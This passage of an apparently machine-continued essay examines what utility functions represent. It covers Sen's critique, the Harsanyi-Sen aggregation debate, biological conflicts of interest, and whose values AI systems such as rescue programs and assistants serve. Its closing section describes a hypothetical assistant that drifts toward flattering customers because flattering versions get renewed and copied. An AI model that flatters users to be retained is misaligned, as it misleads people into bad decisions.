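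Other economists assumed selfishness outright. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that self-interest was the first principle of economics, although he thought most real people were "impure" egoists. He defended the assumption for war and trade, where he doubted that anyone acts for the good of all. Sen replied that someone who doesn't act for the good of all may still act for family, friends, neighbours or a social class.

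Sen also distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his example of someone who learns that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes her sick, her concern is sympathy. If she feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is commitment. In *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Peter and Schmid (2005) write that Sen's whole critique depends on separating these two motives from narrow self-interest.

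Suppose two fathers drive their daughters to swimming lessons every Saturday. Each would skip a lesson if the free afternoon were worth $80 to him, but not if it were worth $40. The first father loves watching his daughter swim. The second is bored and cold, but thinks he owes it to her. The same utility function fits both men's choices, although the lessons make one happier and the other less happy. Sen calls the second father's motive commitment, and writes that it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

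The gap is even wider for a trustee. Suppose a woman invests an orphan's inheritance for a fixed fee. She treats a certain $50,000 for the child as equal to a 0.7 chance of $100,000 and nothing otherwise. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100,000, the $50,000 has a utility of 0.7. She takes more risk with her own savings, treating $50,000 as equal to a 0.5 chance of $100,000. Both utility functions describe her choices accurately, but her own finances depend only on the second. The first serves the child if she has judged the child's needs well. If she has misjudged them, her choices are still consistent but may not serve anyone.

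Sen complained that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his view of what ought to happen and his actual choices. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". This criticism applies to an economist who infers a utility function from how a father spends his Saturdays and then reports that the lessons are good for him. It doesn't apply to someone who holds the choice-summary view strictly, because that person claims only that the ordering describes choices.

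### Adding up people's utilities

The same issue arises when someone wants to add up the good of many people. Utilitarians hold that one state of affairs is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians said very little about why we should add people's well-being rather than combine it in some other way. Harsanyi thought that expected utility theory could supply the reason.

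His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over outcomes that affect them. There is one ranking of the lotteries for each person, by how good they are for that person, and one overall ranking. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

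Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking then follows the sum of people's expected utilities, if we choose a suitable unit for each person's utility scale.

A case with two people, Mia and Noah, shows how the conditions imply this result. Each can end up in poor, moderate or full health, with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. Policy P gives both of them moderate health. Policy Q gives Mia full health and leaves Noah in poor health, and policy R does the reverse. Suppose Q and R are equally good overall.

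If a coin toss decides between Q and R, each person has an even chance of full or poor health, which is worse for each of them than moderate health for certain (0.5 against 0.7). P is therefore better than the coin toss, by the third condition. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good policies is as good as either of them, so P is also better than Q. The sums give the same ranking, since P scores 1.4 and Q scores 1.

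Harsanyi's other theorem, the impartial observer theorem, reaches a similar conclusion from the choices of someone who maximizes expected utility and has an equal chance of being any member of society.

Sen objected that the theorems are about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarianism is about sums of well-being. Suppose that poor, moderate and full health give each person 0, 0.49 and 1 units of well-being, so their utilities are the square roots of well-being, as they were for the cautious shopper. Policy P then contains 0.98 units of well-being and Q contains 1. A utilitarian would choose Q, but Harsanyi's conditions still require P. Following them amounts to adding up the square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to gains for people who have less. Philosophers call a view of this kind prioritarianism, a rival of utilitarianism.

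Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen considered one of Harsanyi's results "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

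Harsanyi did answer, though not quite to the point. He said that people who accept his conditions will choose policies just as utilitarians do, and that refusing to call the utilities a measure of welfare would only be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined a critic asking what Sen's welfare numbers meant if they weren't von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, and answered that they reflected his introspection about how well off people are.

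Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was ever a separate quantity for him to confuse with utility. Before decision theory, she argues, people could probably use words like "well-being" to rank outcomes for a person, but the words' meaning didn't settle exactly how much better one outcome was than another. Harsanyi proposed one of several ways to make the word precise. If so, the question whether moderate health is "really" worth 0.7 or 0.49 is only about what the word means.

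The health example partly supports her. Anyone who accepts the three conditions has to choose P, whatever they call the 0.7. But a critic who believes in an independent scale of well-being can reject one of the starting rankings instead. On that scale, an even chance of full or poor health gives Mia 0.5 units on average, slightly more than 0.49, so the critic could say the gamble is better for her even though she would turn it down. The two sides then disagree about what is good for Mia when she faces a risk, not just about words.

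In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considers replies to Sen that draw on measurement theory. He grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse, in one such reply, identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think their reply gives Harsanyi the normative argument Harsanyi needs.

A separate problem is that Mia's and Noah's utilities are on different scales, each set by that person's own choices. We can't tell from their rankings whether a step from 0 to 1 matters as much for her as for him. The example treated them equally only because we supposed that Q and R were equally good. An overall ranking that counted Mia's gains a thousand times as heavily as Noah's would also satisfy all three conditions. Greaves accepts this criticism. Harsanyi's theorem alone therefore supports at most a weighted sum, and someone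 still has to decide how much each person's interests count.

Other critics reject the conditions. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to the overall ranking. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good, then independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to one of them. Many people think the coin toss is fairer.

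Harsanyi and most of his commentators also start from what people prefer instead of what is good for them, which raises the problem of Sen's altruists again. Suppose a mother and her son have one concert ticket. She would get 3 units of enjoyment from the concert and he would get 2. He cares only about his own enjoyment, but she gives his the same weight as hers. If she goes, her utility is 3 and his is 0. If he goes, each of them has a utility of 2. Total utility then rises from 3 to 4 although total enjoyment falls from 3 to 2, because adding their utilities counts the son's enjoyment twice.

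### Nursing mothers and fearless rats

Mothers who breastfeed give up energy and sleep for their babies' benefit. Economists can explain this with a family utility function like Gary Becker's, in which a parent's utility depends on how well the children are doing. In this model, a mother nurses because her baby's gain matters more to her than the effort.

Biologists explain why a mother nurses her child by the copies of her genes that the child carries, which is the reasoning behind inclusive fitness. A baby has an even chance of carrying a copy of any given rare gene its mother has. A gene that makes mothers nurse can therefore spread through the babies that survive because of it. The mother's comfort and the baby's happiness affect this calculation only if they affect survival or reproduction.

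The two explanations are compatible, since selection may have produced mothers who care about their babies. But the biological one makes it harder to speak of a single family interest. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour different weaning times in mothers and infants. Suppose a mother's children all have the same father, and another month of nursing would raise her baby's chance of survival by 0.10 but reduce the expected number of surviving younger siblings by 0.15, because she would have her next child later.

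For a rare gene in the mother, each child counts as half a copy, so another month of nursing changes the expected number of copies by 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.15 = −0.025, and selection favours mothers who wean now. For a rare gene in the baby, the baby counts as a full copy and each sibling as half, so the change is 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.15 = +0.025, and selection favours babies who cry for more. If the mother gives in after two weeks, a utility function can describe her decision, but that timing doesn't maximize the expected copies of either her genes or the baby's.

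An animal's choices can also benefit an unrelated organism, such as a parasite. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins argued that an organism's phenotype, its set of observable traits, should include its genes' effects outside its body, such as a beaver's dam. A parasite's genes can similarly affect its host's behaviour.

The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* infects many animals, including rats, but can reproduce sexually only in cats and their relatives. In 2000 Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald reported an experiment in which rats explored pens with one corner that smelled of the rat itself, one of rabbit, one of cat, and one with no added animal smell. Healthy rats avoided the cat-scented corner. Infected rats avoided it much less, and some seemed to prefer it.

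An infected rat could rank the four corners consistently, and trade a preferred corner against food just as a healthy rat would. A utility function would then fit its choices. But if those choices lead the rat to a cat, the rat dies and the parasite gets into the animal it needs. We can't learn this from the utility function alone, because it also depends on the parasite's life cycle and the fact that cats kill rats.

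Later experiments have given conflicting results on whether the infection reduces fear of cats specifically or makes rodents bolder in general, and the change may be a side effect of the infection rather than an adaptation of the parasite. Either way, the danger to the rat is the same. The infection may also change what the rat wants or fears. If so, the utility function would describe a real state inside the rat that causes its choices, but acting on that state would still be bad for the rat.

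### One rescue or a hundred

Machines usually act for somebody, but it often isn't clear for whom. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). A self-driving car might act on behalf of its owner, who would otherwise have been driving, or on behalf of a designer or regulator who controls thousands of cars at once. Thoma argues that how much risk the machine should take depends on whom it acts for, even if everyone agrees about which outcomes are better.

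In her main example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody.

| Where the team goes | One emergency | A hundred independent emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| First accident | 1 person saved | 100 people saved |
| Second accident | 3 or 0 saved, 1.5 on average | 150 saved on average, with about a 0.04 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100 |

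Thoma thinks that many human coordinators who faced this choice once would choose the first accident, and that they would be neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to set the rule for a hundred such emergencies, always choosing the first accident is almost certain to save fewer people, so the caution that seemed reasonable in one emergency seems excessive.

A utility function can describe the cautious coordinator. If saving nobody has utility 0, saving one person 1 and saving three people 1.8, the first accident has an expected utility of 1 and the second 0.9. But Thoma points out that designers usually treat the objective as a measure of how well the machine achieves its goal. If every life counts equally, saving three people must score 3, and a machine that maximizes the expected score must go to the second accident. This would be true even if the chance of saving three people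 were only 34 per cent, because the expected score would still be 1.02. The usual design method therefore favours the designer's side, often without anyone having argued for it.

The designer's argument is weaker when the advantage is small. With a 34 per cent chance of success, always choosing the second accident would still have about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people over a hundred emergencies, and about an 8 per cent chance over ten thousand. The argument also requires the emergencies to be independent, as Thoma assumes. If one software fault could make every risky rescue fail together, as bad weather hit every risk-taking animal at once, repeating the choice would not protect against saving fewer people.

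Thoma gives reasons for both perspectives. People reasonably disagree about risk, so letting users choose their own settings respects their views. If a designer doesn't know a user's attitude, one attractive rule is to adopt the most cautious of the reasonable ones, as a careful trustee might. Users may also have to live with the memory of an accident. In favor of the designer's perspective, designers control many choices at once, and cautious machines may lead to more deaths in total. Luck also partly determines which owners' cars ever face an emergency, which is a reason to hold the company responsible instead of the unlucky owners.

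Sometimes users and designers want the same rule. If all cars drove to prevent traffic jams, every owner would benefit, so even a selfish owner could accept a common setting. The rescue case is different, because a coordinator who prefers the certain rescue gains nothing when other centres take risks. Thoma concludes that we have to pick one perspective before we can design the machine, even if we divide responsibility between users and designers.

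The people waiting for rescue have interests too. Suppose someone knows she will be one of the victims and has an equal chance of being any of them. Each victim is either saved or not, so her chance of rescue depends only on the average number of people saved. She should want the team to go to the second accident, even if there will only ever be one emergency. This is a simple case of Harsanyi's impartial observer. Her preference seems a good reason for a machine that rescues strangers to be risk-neutral about lives, whoever owns it, although Diamond's worry about fairness also applies.

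The same reasoning doesn't extend to a program that invests people's pensions, where there is a much stronger case for following the user's caution. A bank with ten thousand customers can expect bold investments to do better on average if the customers' risks are independent. But that average doesn't help a customer who loses her pension, and she may need the money more than a luckier customer needs a second house.

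### Whose values a program follows

The same question arises for a program that only gives advice. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth imagine a company that sells a medical diagnostic program to a doctor. The program's advice might reflect the values of society, the company, the doctor or the patient. In a laboratory the designer is often also the user, so the difference doesn't matter there as it does in a hospital.

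Suppose a patient can take a strong painkiller that makes her drowsy or a weaker one that leaves her alert but in some pain. She might choose the weaker one so that she can talk to her grandchildren. Staff on a busy ward might prefer her to sleep, and a company might earn more from the stronger drug. A program can predict the effects of both drugs perfectly and still give her the wrong advice. Poole and Mackworth recommend asking patients about their priorities and being suspicious of any program that gives people advice without first collecting their preferences.

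Designers also have to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Vincent Conitzer, in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that economists and AI researchers usually start with agents that already have definite identities, preferences and beliefs, but a designer has to specify the boundaries and objectives, and to some extent how the agents form beliefs. A taxi company, for example, could give each passenger a separate agent that negotiates for the fastest route, or run one agent that directs every car. The single agent could make one passenger late to save time for ten others. Separate agents would represent each passenger better, but might leave all of them in a traffic jam.

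Some writers on AI use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a system serving many people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the preferences developers collect may not be the kind the theorem is about. Suppose developers ask people whether they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers might measure how much enjoyment the model would bring, but it would not show whether those people, once they consider the law and the writers, think the model should exist.

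People who compare two answers from a language model to help train it are often judging them by a standard the developers set, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness, rather than expressing their own interests. A person may pick an answer she finds boring because it is accurate, and the reward model that developers train on these comparisons then reflects her judgment about that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a finding that combining many people's comparisons in the usual way is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives each option a point for every option a voter ranks below it. This rule ignores how strongly people feel. If two of three people find a joke slightly funnier than a plain answer, the joke wins by two points to one, even if it demeans the third person.

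Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers should instead align a system with norms for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A general assistant would be held to the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people. They accept that a single reward function may be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price.

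The proposal resembles how we judge trustees, by the duties of their job. Those duties can require a trustee to refuse when an orphan asks for all the money in the trust at once. A system held to such norms is better than one that does whatever scores highest with its users. But a company that wrote the norms alone could define a good assistant as one that recommends the company's products. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the affected people to help write them, and suggest giving some of those people more say than others. For instance, copyright holders might get a veto over copying, and the people most exposed to a harm might have the most influence over what counts as harmful.

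A machine's design could also spread without serving its users or its designers. Suppose a company tries several versions of an assistant each month and copies whichever one customers renew most often. If customers tend to renew versions that flatter them, flattery will become more common, even if it leads customers into bad decisions and the company never intended it. The process would favour whatever gets a version copied, much as natural selection favours whatever gets a gene copied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include evolutionary analysis among the alternatives to treating AI systems as maximizers of expected utility.

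A flattering assistant may get copied, as genes do, without representing its own survival, just as a desert plant need not represent its descendants. Being good at getting copied doesn't give the assistant a welfare of its own either. A utility function fitted to its answers would show at most that it favours flattery. To find out whether selection for getting copied has shaped a particular product, we would have to look at which versions the company kept and why.
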